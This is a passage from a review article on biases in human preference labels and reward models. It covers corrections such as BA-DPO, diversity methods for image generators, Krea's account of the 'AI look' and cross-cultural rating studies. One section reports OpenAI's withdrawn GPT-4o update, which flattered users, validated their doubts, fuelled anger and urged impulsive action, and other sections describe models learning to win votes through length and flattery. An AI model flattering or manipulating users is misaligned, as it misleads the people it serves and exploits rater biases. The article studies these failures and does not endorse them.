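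The edit can remove more than the bias. Suppose the weights are 1 for quality and 0.3 for length, and the estimated direction for length includes a little quality, so C is (0.2, 1). With λ at 1, the new weights are about 0.90 for quality and −0.18 for length. The reward model would favour short answers and place less weight on quality.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks designed to expose biases. Combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on a set built from LMArena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. On this last set, one reward model's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, while another's rose from 22.9% to 39.7%, which is still worse than guessing.

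When the researchers used one edited reward model to select answers and train two language models, the answers became less wordy and less flattering, and their quality stayed similar. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of test, though here another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers.

### Estimating each rater's bias

Movva and colleagues changed a reward model's behaviour by swapping labels, which requires someone to decide which labels are wrong. BA-DPO keeps the labels and estimates how much of each vote comes from bias. The developer names a feature, and the method gives rater k a number $\theta_k$ for how much that person favours it. The chance that the rater prefers answer A becomes

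$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big),$$

where δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The extra term stays outside the generator, so training can attribute part of a vote to the rater instead of to the answer.

At the start of ordinary DPO, every vote has a weight of 0.5 in training the generator. If θ is 0.8, a vote for the longer answer has a weight of σ(−0.8), or 0.31, and a vote for the shorter one has a weight of 0.69. If longer answers win 69% of otherwise equal comparisons, the votes for longer and shorter answers cancel out, since 0.69 × 0.31 equals 0.31 × 0.69.

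The votes alone can't determine how biased the raters are as a group. If every rater's bias θ rises by the same amount and the reward for the feature falls by that amount, the predicted votes stay the same. Votes from people who share a bias for long answers therefore look the same as votes from people who choose long answers because they are better. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was before tuning, but the developer can set a target instead. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative.

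In the first experiment with BA-DPO, simulated raters favoured answers signed with certain names. The smaller model chose a name associated with women about 50% of the time before tuning, 96% after DPO and 54% to 55% after BA-DPO. Across two kinds of name bias and two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the change caused by DPO. The result was weaker with real raters' judgements from MultiPref.

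| Model | Before tuning | DPO | BA-DPO, one θ for everyone | BA-DPO, θ for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 289 tokens | 385 | 341 | 335 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 310 tokens | 378 | 344 | 347 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. Estimating a separate bias for each rater made little difference, because a generator has no information about who will rate its answer and so can learn only the bias that raters share. The individual estimates are still useful for finding biased raters, since they correlated with the true values at 0.95 or higher in the simulation.

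The researchers also tested how well the reward implied by the tuned model predicted held-out votes. After DPO, the smaller model predicted votes 12.6 points more accurately when the two answers differed in length than when they did not, which suggests that it relied on length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 1.9 points or less. However, the starting models had already trained on the answers that most raters preferred. Any preference for length they learned then would remain, since BA-DPO is meant only to prevent further growth.

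### Keeping variety in images

Both methods in *ImageReFL* rely on the fact that an image generator settles the composition early and adds detail later. The first method, combined generation, uses the original generator for the early steps and the tuned one for the rest. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching after 10 of 40 steps raised the DINO measure of variety from 0.172 to 0.220, while the HPSv2.1 score fell only from 37.8 to 36.8.

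The second method, ImageReFL, trains the generator to improve real photographs that have had noise added. The tuned generator learns to make its changes late, so it can take over for just the last 10 steps. Variety was again 0.220, and the HPSv2.1 score was 37.0. Both methods require keeping two versions of the generator.

D²-Align changes the reward instead. HPSv2.1 turns the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers and scores how closely they match. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that it gives glossy images high scores even when they don't suit the prompt, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers those scores. They therefore froze the generator and learned a general adjustment to the prompt's numbers that gives the generator's images the highest score. They then tuned the generator on the adjusted reward. Since its original images already score well, tuning probably changes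 them less. This kept or slightly increased all four kinds of variety, but the GenEval score still fell from 0.663 to 0.636.

Zhai and colleagues' method, SatisDive, changes how a generator produces a set of images without changing the generator itself. It prioritises raising the reward of images below a cutoff and increasing the differences between those above it. At equal variety, the lowest-scoring image in a set scored up to 0.70 points higher on ImageReward than with an existing selection method. This makes sets of images more useful, but it doesn't correct the reward model's biases.

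### Learning from photographs

Chen, Deng and colleagues replace raters' choices with professional photographs. They argue that choosing between two generated images can reward the less faulty one without showing the generator what a good image looks like.

One method finds the most prominent part of a photograph and has an older generator repaint it, which usually adds visible faults. The original photograph becomes the chosen image and the damaged copy the rejected one. Training first moves the newer generator towards the photographs in general, then applies DPO to 512 of these pairs. This raised the average HPSv3 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 10.0 to 12.8, while ordinary DPO on about 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic reached 10.8.

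This comparison favours the photographs, because they came from the dataset used to train HPSv3. PickScore also selected the 512 pairs, after a filter removed the less colourful photographs, so the method still depends on earlier raters' taste, including any preference for vivid colour. Without these filters, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still did about as well on most measures as it did with ordinary DPO, so the selection doesn't explain all the gain.

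Photographs may not be essential either. When the researchers applied the same method to popular generated images from the website Civitai, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher on all six automatic measures than it did with photographs. That could mean the popular images were better examples, or that the scoring models give higher scores to the polished look of generated images.

### Which corrections people have checked

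The corrections for image generators have more direct human evidence than those for text.

| Method | Who or what judged the results | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReFL | 20 people, 4,800 votes | More varied than ReFL in 69% to 77% of comparisons |
| D²-Align | 20 people, 100 prompts | Best overall of five generators in 48% of choices |
| Learning from photographs | 18 people, 60 prompts | Preferred to ordinary DPO for 9 of 15 anime prompts and 10 of 15 concept-art prompts |
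| BA-DPO | A reward model for the answers, held-back human votes for the implied reward | Less reliance on length, no clear loss of quality |
| BiasReducer | Benchmarks for the reward models, Claude Sonnet 5 for the answers | Less wordy and flattering, similar quality |
| SatisDive | Reward models and computed image differences | Higher minimum reward at equal variety |
| Length penalty | Automatic tests | Shorter but less accurate answers |

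The user studies are small, and the researchers who developed each method ran them. A result of 9 out of 15 prompts could easily be chance. The ImageReFL study does show why reward model scores need human checks. When ReFL and ImageReFL were each used to tune the generator SDXL on the reward model HPSv2.1, ReFL scored higher on that model (39.3 against 37.0), but people found ImageReFL's pictures more attractive in 72% of comparisons.

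Human preference can be a poor test of a correction, because removing a bias that most people share may make outputs less popular. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, people found ImageReFL's pictures more varied in 74% of comparisons but more attractive in only 46%. For text, asking people which answer they prefer could bring back the preference for length or confidence that a correction had removed. Checking answers against known solutions, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids this problem where such solutions exist.

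## What developers report about released models

Most of the training experiments above used small or open models, because few outside researchers can afford to retrain a large one. Companies that release models can describe what happened at full scale, with their own raters and users. But they usually change several things between versions and have little commercial reason to undo them one at a time to find a cause. They also choose what to disclose, so their explanations are more doubtful when they promote a new product than when they are embarrassing to the company.

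### The "AI look"

Many people recognise generated images by their style. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), a blog post, describes this "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* adds smooth textures and generic compositions to the list, but both descriptions are impressions rather than measurements.

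Krea, a company that sells image tools, released FLUX.1 Krea on July 31, 2025 as a generator without this look. Krea built it with Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX generators. In its release post, quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, Krea partly blames the aesthetic predictors that developers use to select training images for the look. Krea says LAION's predictor strongly favours women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. The audit by Taylor and colleagues supports the claim about women, but its caption analysis did not test the other three.

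Scoring models may also be unable to distinguish real skin from waxy skin. LoRA AI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model*, an unsigned summary of Krea's post, notes that many of these models are versions of CLIP that process images at 224 by 224 pixels. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has about 21 times as many pixels, so shrinking it to that size removes much of the fine texture. Such a model could hardly reward realistic pores, even if its raters had preferred them.

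### Symmetry and pooled tastes

According to Weights & Biases, Krea found that public preference datasets often introduced a bias towards symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), another summary of Krea's findings, also mentions simple symmetric compositions, but attributes them to mixing different tastes. Neither summary gives the number of symmetrical images before and after training.

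The claim is consistent with VisionReward's small positive weight for symmetry, but raters could produce this result without liking symmetry itself. For example, if they reject images with malformed bodies, a generator may learn to make more front-facing portraits because these are easier to get right.

Krea argues that a generator tuned on the combined choices of users with different tastes can end up pleasing nobody. Its example is one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Suppose each gives their own favourite style a reward of 0, a compromise −1 and the other person's favourite −4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the photography fan picks the compromise over a fashion photograph σ(−1), or 27%, of the time, and the other user picks it σ(3), or 95%, of the time. The compromise, which is neither user's favourite, therefore wins 61% of their combined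 comparisons with fashion photographs and, by symmetry, 61% of those with drawings.

This depends on how strongly people dislike each other's styles. If each user gives their favourite style a reward of 3 and everything else 0, the compromise wins only 27% of comparisons with either style. A reward model trained on these choices would favour the two distinct styles over the compromise.

Bland images could also win because most raters like them. Researchers could use Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers to check whether individual users favour simple, symmetrical images or whether the preference appears only in the combined votes.

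### Labels from people with one taste

Krea collected its own preference labels for FLUX.1 Krea. LoRA AI reports that the annotators knew the model's strengths and weaknesses well, and that Krea collected the labels to match one clear artistic direction. Krea recommends this approach only for aesthetics. It says that large and varied datasets help with anatomy, text and matching the prompt, where there is a right answer.

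Krea found that fewer than a million examples were enough for good results, though Pick-a-Pic also has fewer than a million pairs. Krea's dataset differs more clearly in its labels, which came from people who knew the model and worked towards one taste. This approach replaces the bias of a pooled taste with that of the company's own. Weights & Biases describes it as intentional mode collapse.

Something other than the new labels may have removed the AI look. Krea started from an early version of FLUX that had not gone through the usual aesthetic tuning. It trained this version on hand-picked images and on outputs from its earlier generator, Krea 1, before using any preference labels. None of these accounts compares FLUX.1 Krea with a version that differs only in its preference labels.

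The evidence that FLUX.1 Krea succeeded is also limited. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* claims that the generator overcomes the AI look and matches the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference assessments, but gives no win rates or number of raters. If people strongly preferred the AI look, removing it should have made raters choose the model less often. An equal result could mean that they don't prefer the AI look, or that other improvements offset its removal.

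*The Rise of Opinionated Models* includes an informal comparison with an OpenAI generator. Its author had a language model describe three photographs, gave the descriptions to both generators and judged the results, knowing which generator had made each image. The author criticised the shiny skin and heavy background blur in OpenAI's portrait, but the prompt had asked for blur by specifying a shallow depth of field and a "soft bokeh effect".

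### Faults that Krea found a year later

Krea released its next generator, Krea 2, on June 22, 2026. This time the stated aim was a wide range of styles. Lee, Millon and colleagues (2026) report in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that they used aesthetic filters in pretraining only to remove extremely poor images, and that they tried to exclude all AI-generated images.

Preference training had two stages. The first used many synthetic pairs, and the second used only human labels, again collected in-house from people who knew the model's quirks. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined separate rewards for aesthetics, matching the prompt, readable text and avoiding structural errors.

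Lee and colleagues also describe faults they met along the way:

| Fault | Where it appeared | Krea's response |
|---|---|---|
| High saturation and poor textures | Before supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on a small set of hand-picked images |
| Fine visual noise | Preference optimisation | Changed the DPO loss |
| Extra fingers, malformed limbs, distorted text | Reinforcement learning for aesthetics and prompt match | Added a reward model that detects these errors |
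| A single "house style" | Training of the model that expands prompts | Added a reward for variety |

The first fault, high saturation, complicates Krea's earlier explanation of the AI look. The saturation was high before anyone compared the generator's outputs, so preference labels for Krea 2 can't have caused it. Aesthetic predictors are also a less likely cause, because Krea did not use their scores to favour attractive images in the generator's training. Human taste could still have influenced the generator through its training images, since people tend to publish the photographs and artworks they find most striking.

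The visual noise seems to come from the training method. DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected images, and the gap can widen even when both images become less likely. If the chosen image's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected image's falls by 3, the gap grows by 2, just as it would if the chosen image's had risen by 2 and the rejected image's had stayed the same. The lost probability has to go to other images, which may be worse than either. Lee and colleagues observed this with several mixtures of preference data, and they think it pushed the generator away from what it had learned in pretraining.

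The house style arose in a separate language model, which turns a short prompt into a detailed one before it reaches the image generator. Lee and colleagues trained this model partly on the quality of the resulting images. When they reduced the reward for variety too far, the images quickly became more alike, so they kept that reward throughout training. A user could therefore see less variety even if the image generator had not changed.

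Krea still uses general preferences. Its reinforcement learning stage relies mainly on a general aesthetic reward model. Lee and colleagues also cite Krea 2's place in the top 10 of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which ranks image generators by people's votes.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25. Late on April 27 it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

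The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes differ from preference pairs because the user judges a single response, usually without seeing an alternative, and most users can choose not to vote. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. The same preference appeared in the regressions on preference pairs for some datasets.

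A small change in the balance between rewards can make training encourage flattery. As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives flattery −0.3 and user feedback gives it +0.5. If feedback has 30% of the weight, the total is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.06, so training discourages flattery. At 45%, the total is +0.06, so training encourages it. Starting from 25%, two changes that each add 10 percentage points to the weight of feedback would look safe when tested separately but would encourage flattery when combined. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

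OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test compared versions of the model in ordinary use, and Krea's account has no such comparison. But the test doesn't show that people liked the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the positive results, a decision it now calls wrong.

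People may also like a flattering answer at first and object to it later. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This resembles the complaint that a quick choice can differ from someone's considered judgement. However, the people who objected may not be those who gave a thumbs-up, so the case does not show that individual users changed their minds.

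Other parts of the update could have contributed. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, it also mentions deliberate adjustments to the model's default personality. OpenAI would have to train the same update without the votes to measure their effect, and it describes no such test in either account. Its explanation is still more credible than a sales claim, because the company admits releasing the update despite its testers' doubts.

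### The Llama 4 version that was not released

Also in April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. The company advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place at the time. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the downloadable one. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. Many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. When the downloadable version joined the leaderboard, it came 32nd.

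The two versions came from the same developer and competed on the same website, so the gap between them is unusually good evidence that tuning can raise a model's popularity with LMArena's users. It is weaker evidence that style alone caused the gap. LMArena's operators reported that style and tone were important factors, but Meta did not publish the training details needed to compare the versions. The experimental version may also have given more useful answers to the kinds of questions people ask there.

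A developer can also inflate a model's rating by testing several versions privately and announcing only the highest result. If ten versions are equally strong and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. That is too small to explain a fall of 30 places by itself, but it would add to any real advantage the experimental version had.

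## Visual preferences compared across cultures

Many of the ratings discussed so far came from English speakers in a few countries. Whether a generator trained on them suits people elsewhere depends on how visual taste differs between cultures. People in different cultures may differ in which preferences they have, how strong those preferences are, or which objects they apply them to. As an example of the last difference, viewers in two countries may both like pictures of fresh food, but if only one group associates convenience stores with fresh meals, the two groups will rate a picture of a convenience-store lunch differently.

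Cultural differences in the strength of a preference affect training differently from differences in its direction. Suppose 80% of raters in one country and 60% in another choose the symmetrical image from otherwise equal pairs. If each country supplies half the ratings, symmetry wins 70% of the comparisons. A generator tuned on these ratings shifts toward symmetry, which both groups prefer, but further than the second group wants. If 80% of raters in one country and 20% in the other choose the symmetrical image, the two preferences cancel out.

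### Symmetry among Namibian and German participants

Mühlenbeck, Liebal and colleagues (2016) compared orangutans and two groups of people in *Differences in the Visual Perception of Symmetric Patterns in Orangutans*. The two groups were 27 Hai//om, hunter-gatherers in northern Namibia, and 25 pupils from Hamburg and Berlin. Most of these people were children or teenagers. The researchers expected the Germans to be more used to geometrical shapes, because they live among straight streets and buildings and learn more geometry at school.

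German and Hai//om participants saw 60 pairs of patterns, one symmetrical and one not, made of black-and-white triangles. Each pair appeared for three seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Both groups looked slightly longer at the symmetrical pattern, which received about 53% of the Germans' viewing time and 54% of the Hai//om's. The difference between the groups was not significant.

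Participants then looked at 15 of the pairs again and pointed to the pattern they found more beautiful. Of 24 Germans, 20 mostly chose the symmetrical pattern and four mostly chose the asymmetrical one. Of 18 Hai//om, nine mostly chose symmetry, eight mostly chose asymmetry and one was evenly split. The two groups had looked at the patterns in much the same way, but only the Germans clearly found symmetry more beautiful. These choices are more relevant to training data than the viewing times are, because raters also supply choices.

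The difference in choices is weaker evidence than it looks. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value between about 0.04 and 0.08, depending on how one treats the tie. Even if two-thirds of all young Hai//om leaned towards symmetry, about one in six samples of 17 would contain nine or fewer who did. The researchers also excluded nine Hai//om, a third of the group, from this part because they had not understood the task or the software had failed, so some of the others may have understood the question differently from the Germans.

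If the difference is real, experience could explain it. The Chinese four-year-olds in Huang and colleagues' experiment favoured symmetrical drawings only after playing with some, and German pupils see far more symmetrical patterns than the Hai//om do. But the German and Hai//om groups differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't test this explanation.

The result may also not extend beyond abstract patterns. Mühlenbeck and colleagues cite research with hunter-gatherers in Tanzania as evidence that a preference for symmetrical faces is not limited to industrial societies. They also cite a study in which people preferred symmetry more strongly in women's faces than in monkeys' faces or abstract art. A group could therefore like symmetry in faces and be indifferent to it in patterns.

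### Background and subject

A better-established difference is how much of a picture the background takes up. In *Culture and Aesthetic Preference* (2008), the psychologist Takahiko Masuda and colleagues compared East Asian and Western art in museums, then asked people to draw landscapes and photograph a sitter. Traditional East Asian art gave more room to the surroundings than Western art, which concentrated on the main subject. The East Asian and American participants differed in the same way in the pictures they made and the portraits they preferred.

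Both groups can value good composition in a portrait but disagree about which portraits have it. In the comparisons used to train a reward model, raters in one country might therefore prefer a close-up while raters in another prefer the alternative, even if the prompt and image quality are the same. The study used drawings and photographs, so it doesn't show how often this difference would change a choice between generated images.

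### Raters in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, showed the same images to raters in three regions. The images were real photographs and the outputs of two generators, showing bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. In one task, a rater saw a reference image and two others, chose which of the two had an object more similar to the one in the reference, and then chose which of the two was more appealing. Each set had one rater from each region. After quality checks, the researchers had ratings from 20 people in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia.

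Raters from different regions agreed less about appeal than about similarity. They tended to agree about appeal when one image was clearly of lower quality, and to disagree when both were good. A better generator could increase disagreement because it produces fewer images that everyone rejects.

Raters in Southeast Asia were more likely than those in the other two regions to pick the same image as both more appealing and more similar to the reference. Appeal and similarity may be more closely linked in their taste, or they may have taken "appealing" to mean closer to the reference. In all three regions, raters picked the same image for both questions least often when the images showed their own region. Hall and colleagues suggest that people who know a place well judge the appeal of its images by more than similarity.

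This design cannot separate regional taste from individual taste, because each region had only one rater per item. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of finding image A more appealing than image B. Two raters then agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and all three agree 37% of the time, even though the regions don't differ. To find a regional difference, the researchers would need to show that two people from the same region agree more often than two people from different regions. The researchers recommend using several raters per region in future.

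Some qualities appealed to raters in more than one place. Raters tended to prefer new, clean cars to rusty ones and colourful pots to dull ones, and they often chose realistic images with a large, clear main object. But some raters gave more weight to an attractive background, even when it was a stereotype of the region. Hall and colleagues base these observations on examples and don't report how common each preference was.

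In another task, the raters also differed over whether objects and backgrounds looked like those of a given region. People from outside the region were often readier to accept a stereotype, such as a rural scene with basic buildings for Africa or a plate of meat and potatoes for Europe. People from the region more often accepted ordinary objects with no distinctive features. Some Southeast Asian raters also rejected images of a "storefront in Southeast Asia" that raters elsewhere accepted as storefronts. If outsiders supply the labels for such prompts, a reward model can learn to favour the stereotype even if every rater tries to judge accuracy.

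### American and Chinese raters of the same images

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found much sharper disagreement in *Jury Duty*. They generated 626 images of food, clothing and architecture, half with American subjects and half with mainland Chinese ones, using the same generator and similar lighting and composition throughout. Five American and five Chinese raters answered an opinion question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5.

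Both groups placed the American subjects clearly at one end of a scale from Chinese to American and the Chinese subjects at the other, but their opinions of the images differed. Across images, the average American and Chinese ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by a mean of 1.77 points.

Within each group, opinions were fairly consistent. Lee and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

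$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, so individual quirks can't explain the gap between the groups. Hall and colleagues could not make this comparison.

Lee and colleagues chose many of the questions because they expected the answers to differ, so the correlation of −0.12 does not show that the two countries have opposite tastes in general. The Americans also rated images with American subjects 2.20 points higher on average than those with Chinese subjects, while the Chinese raters favoured Chinese subjects by 0.85 points. This difference alone lowers the overall correlation. Within narrower groups of images, the correlations were weakly positive, between 0.04 and 0.39.

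The questions were also more about what the picture showed than how it looked. Someone may rate a convenience-store meal badly because they expect such food to be poor, whatever they think of the lighting. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 30 pairs of real photographs and found the same kind of disagreement, but less of it.

The researchers also gave the questions to six language models that can process images, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones. The models' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese raters, with an average error of 1.03 points compared with 1.37 for the Americans. One reason is that the models rarely gave a 1 or 2, while the Americans often rated Chinese subjects that low. A single agreement score covering both groups would have hidden this difference.

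### Ten countries in CulturalFrames

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, tested whether generated images meet the expectations of people from the culture they depict. They used 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. One prompt described a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding. Four generators made 3,637 images. Three people from the relevant country scored each image on its quality and how well it matched the prompt, then gave an overall score. The match score also covered details the prompt didn't mention but people from the country would expect, such as the sacred fire at the wedding.

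Raters marked the match as less than perfect 44% of the time. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments concerned things the prompt named. In Japan and Iran, most concerned things it did not name, such as clothing, rituals or the local setting. This may mean that raters in Japan and Iran care more about unstated details, or that the generators got more of those details wrong.

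Raters in Asian countries also tended to give lower scores, including for image quality. Each group judged only images of its own country, so the lower scores could reflect worse images, stricter raters or a different use of the scale. Preference pairs avoid the problem of scale use, because a person who scores everything low still has to pick one of the two images. The same people would have to rate images of several countries to separate the other two causes.

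Raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (rank correlation of 0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues contrast this with side-by-side comparisons, where image quality often has the most influence. The order of the questions may have contributed, since raters gave the overall score just after looking for cultural mistakes.

Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.32 for the match with the prompt, 0.28 for quality and 0.36 for the overall score. These values mean the raters disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have by chance. The table compares how closely people's scores followed one another with how closely the two best automatic metrics followed people's scores. UnifiedReward is a reward model trained on human preferences and scores, and VIEScore uses GPT-4o as a judge.

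| Score | Rank correlation between people | UnifiedReward with people | VIEScore with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Both metrics look better when compared with how closely people agreed with one another. For the match with the prompt, UnifiedReward came about four-fifths as close to people's scores as people came to one another's. The failure was clearer for image quality, where UnifiedReward's correlation with people's scores was 0.17 and DeQA, a model trained specifically to judge image quality, had a correlation close to zero. HPSv2 also did relatively badly on the overall score, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of raters and prompts in its training data, though they don't test this.

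Preference training does not necessarily make a metric worse at judging other cultures. UnifiedReward's correlation for the match with the prompt was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it started from, even though its training did not focus on cultural subjects.

### Disagreement within a country

A national average can hide large differences within a country. In CulturalFrames, raters aged 18 to 24 rated how well images matched their prompts at 0.75 out of 1 on average, while those over 44 gave 0.68. Random groups of raters differed by only about 0.01. Men and women differed by 0.02 overall, but the gap was larger in some countries. Women gave higher scores than men in Chile (0.80 against 0.68) and lower scores in China (0.60 against 0.70).

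Some of this disagreement is about how severe a fault is. Two Polish raters both noticed that the dumplings in an image were not proper pierogi, but one scored the image 0 and the other 0.5. More information about Polish food would not have brought their scores closer together.

In *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), small groups from eight countries each scored images of their own country made by Google's Gemini, 312 in all, and then discussed their answers. Each group included a member of the research team. Average agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.53 in the Pakistani group to −0.06 in the Nigerian group, which is slightly worse than chance.

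The discussions suggest several reasons. The Swiss group disagreed about a picture of a person in lederhosen, which are typical of Bavaria in Germany. Two French-speaking members gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, but the only German-speaking member gave it 1. The French speakers may not have known the costume well enough to see the mistake. In the Nigerian group, two men were satisfied with a portrait, but the only woman, also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning. In the South Korean group, only the youngest member objected to faces that she thought promoted a narrow standard of beauty.

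Groups can also agree that an image is stereotyped but disagree about whether that is bad. The Swiss group called every image of Switzerland stereotyped but none demeaning, because the pictures matched the idealised view the country uses to attract tourists. The Ugandan group found 60% of its images demeaning, partly because they showed rural poverty even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. One member worried that such pictures would keep tourists away.

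With three or four people per group, an apparent effect of age, sex or language may be due to one person. The Pakistani and Irish groups, which agreed most, consisted of women of similar ages. Kiden and colleagues plausibly suggest that similar people agree more, so a high alpha may show only that a researcher recruited similar people. Similar caution applies to the high agreement among Lee and colleagues' five-person groups.

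### How recruitment and language affect the comparisons

Small samples of raters can make countries appear to differ when they don't. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade et al., 2025) ranked ten countries by how well generators depicted their buildings, clothing and food, using three raters from each. Suppose people in every country have the same taste, but some are stricter than others, so their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale. The average of three people then has a standard error of 0.5/√3, or 0.29, and the difference between two countries has a standard error of 0.41. Gaps of up to about 0.8 points, or two standard errors, could come from who happened to take part, and having the same raters score more images would not reduce them.

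Recruitment also differed between countries. Bayramli and colleagues recruited raters through universities in Azerbaijan, Pakistan, Ethiopia, South Korea and Indonesia, and through the online platform Prolific in the other five countries. Differences in ratings between Ethiopia and Spain could therefore reflect differences between students and online workers. Nayak and colleagues used Prolific in every country, and their samples ranged from 25 people in Japan to 83 in South Africa. They required raters to have been born and mostly raised in the country, which makes them better judges of its customs but not typical of its population. In Chile, for example, men gave 78% of the ratings.

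Other choices probably make cultures look more alike than they are. Hall and colleagues presented their tasks in English to fluent speakers, who may have seen more foreign films, advertising and websites than many of their neighbours. Lee and colleagues chose raters who knew both cultures well and accept that this probably reduced the disagreement. The Hai//om received instructions in their own language, but a word such as "appealing" or "beautiful" may have no exact equivalent in it, and a difference in wording could affect the comparison with the Germans.

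Familiarity with generated images could also matter. People who see them every day may be tired of the glossy skin and perfect lighting that might impress a newcomer. If experience with AI images varies between countries, the effect of familiarity would look like a cultural difference, although it might disappear within a few years. None of these comparisons separates familiarity from culture. A researcher could do so by asking raters how often they see or make such images, then comparing people with similar experience in different countries.

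## Ratings of text compared across countries

Ratings of text come from much larger international samples than ratings of images. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest survey, which covered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The values people wanted chatbots to express differed much more within each country than between countries.

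### Values in five countries

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country to match the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. Participants read the answers in their own country's language, except in India, where half read them in Hindi and half in English.

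One of the four was the answer that Meta's Llama 3.3 gives by default. The researchers had the same model write the other three to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced position between them. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values stress religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and acceptance of social change.
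- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress tolerance, equality and a say in decisions.

A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Each person's score on each scale was the average of their choices. In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but many scored towards either end.

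The countries' distributions looked similar, although the same two scales separate countries well in the World Values Survey, which includes questions about God, abortion and national pride. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect that requests for productivity tips or travel ideas reveal less of the differences between countries.

The evidence that countries are similar is stronger than the evidence for how much individuals differ. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, so an American who saw about seven prompts on one scale would have had only about three choices counted. The average score of someone who picked at random among the other three answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.41/√3, or 0.24, so many scores far from the middle could be due to chance. Averaging over 3,000 people removes nearly all of this noise from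 the national figures.

Countries differed most clearly in how often people chose the default answer, which was 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Values are unlikely to explain the difference, because the countries scored alike on both scales. Style may have mattered, since the default was the only answer Llama wrote without instructions to express a viewpoint, but the survey did not vary style separately.

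### Preferences that the options hide

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the prompts in English, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two scales. Nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both scales. The human scores are noisy and leave out everyone's choices of the default answer, so the other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival answers.

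This narrow range keeps some preferences out of the data. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and all four answers offer secular comfort. A rater who would have preferred an answer that drew on religious faith has to pick a secular one. Adding more raters, or raters from more countries, would not reveal that preference.

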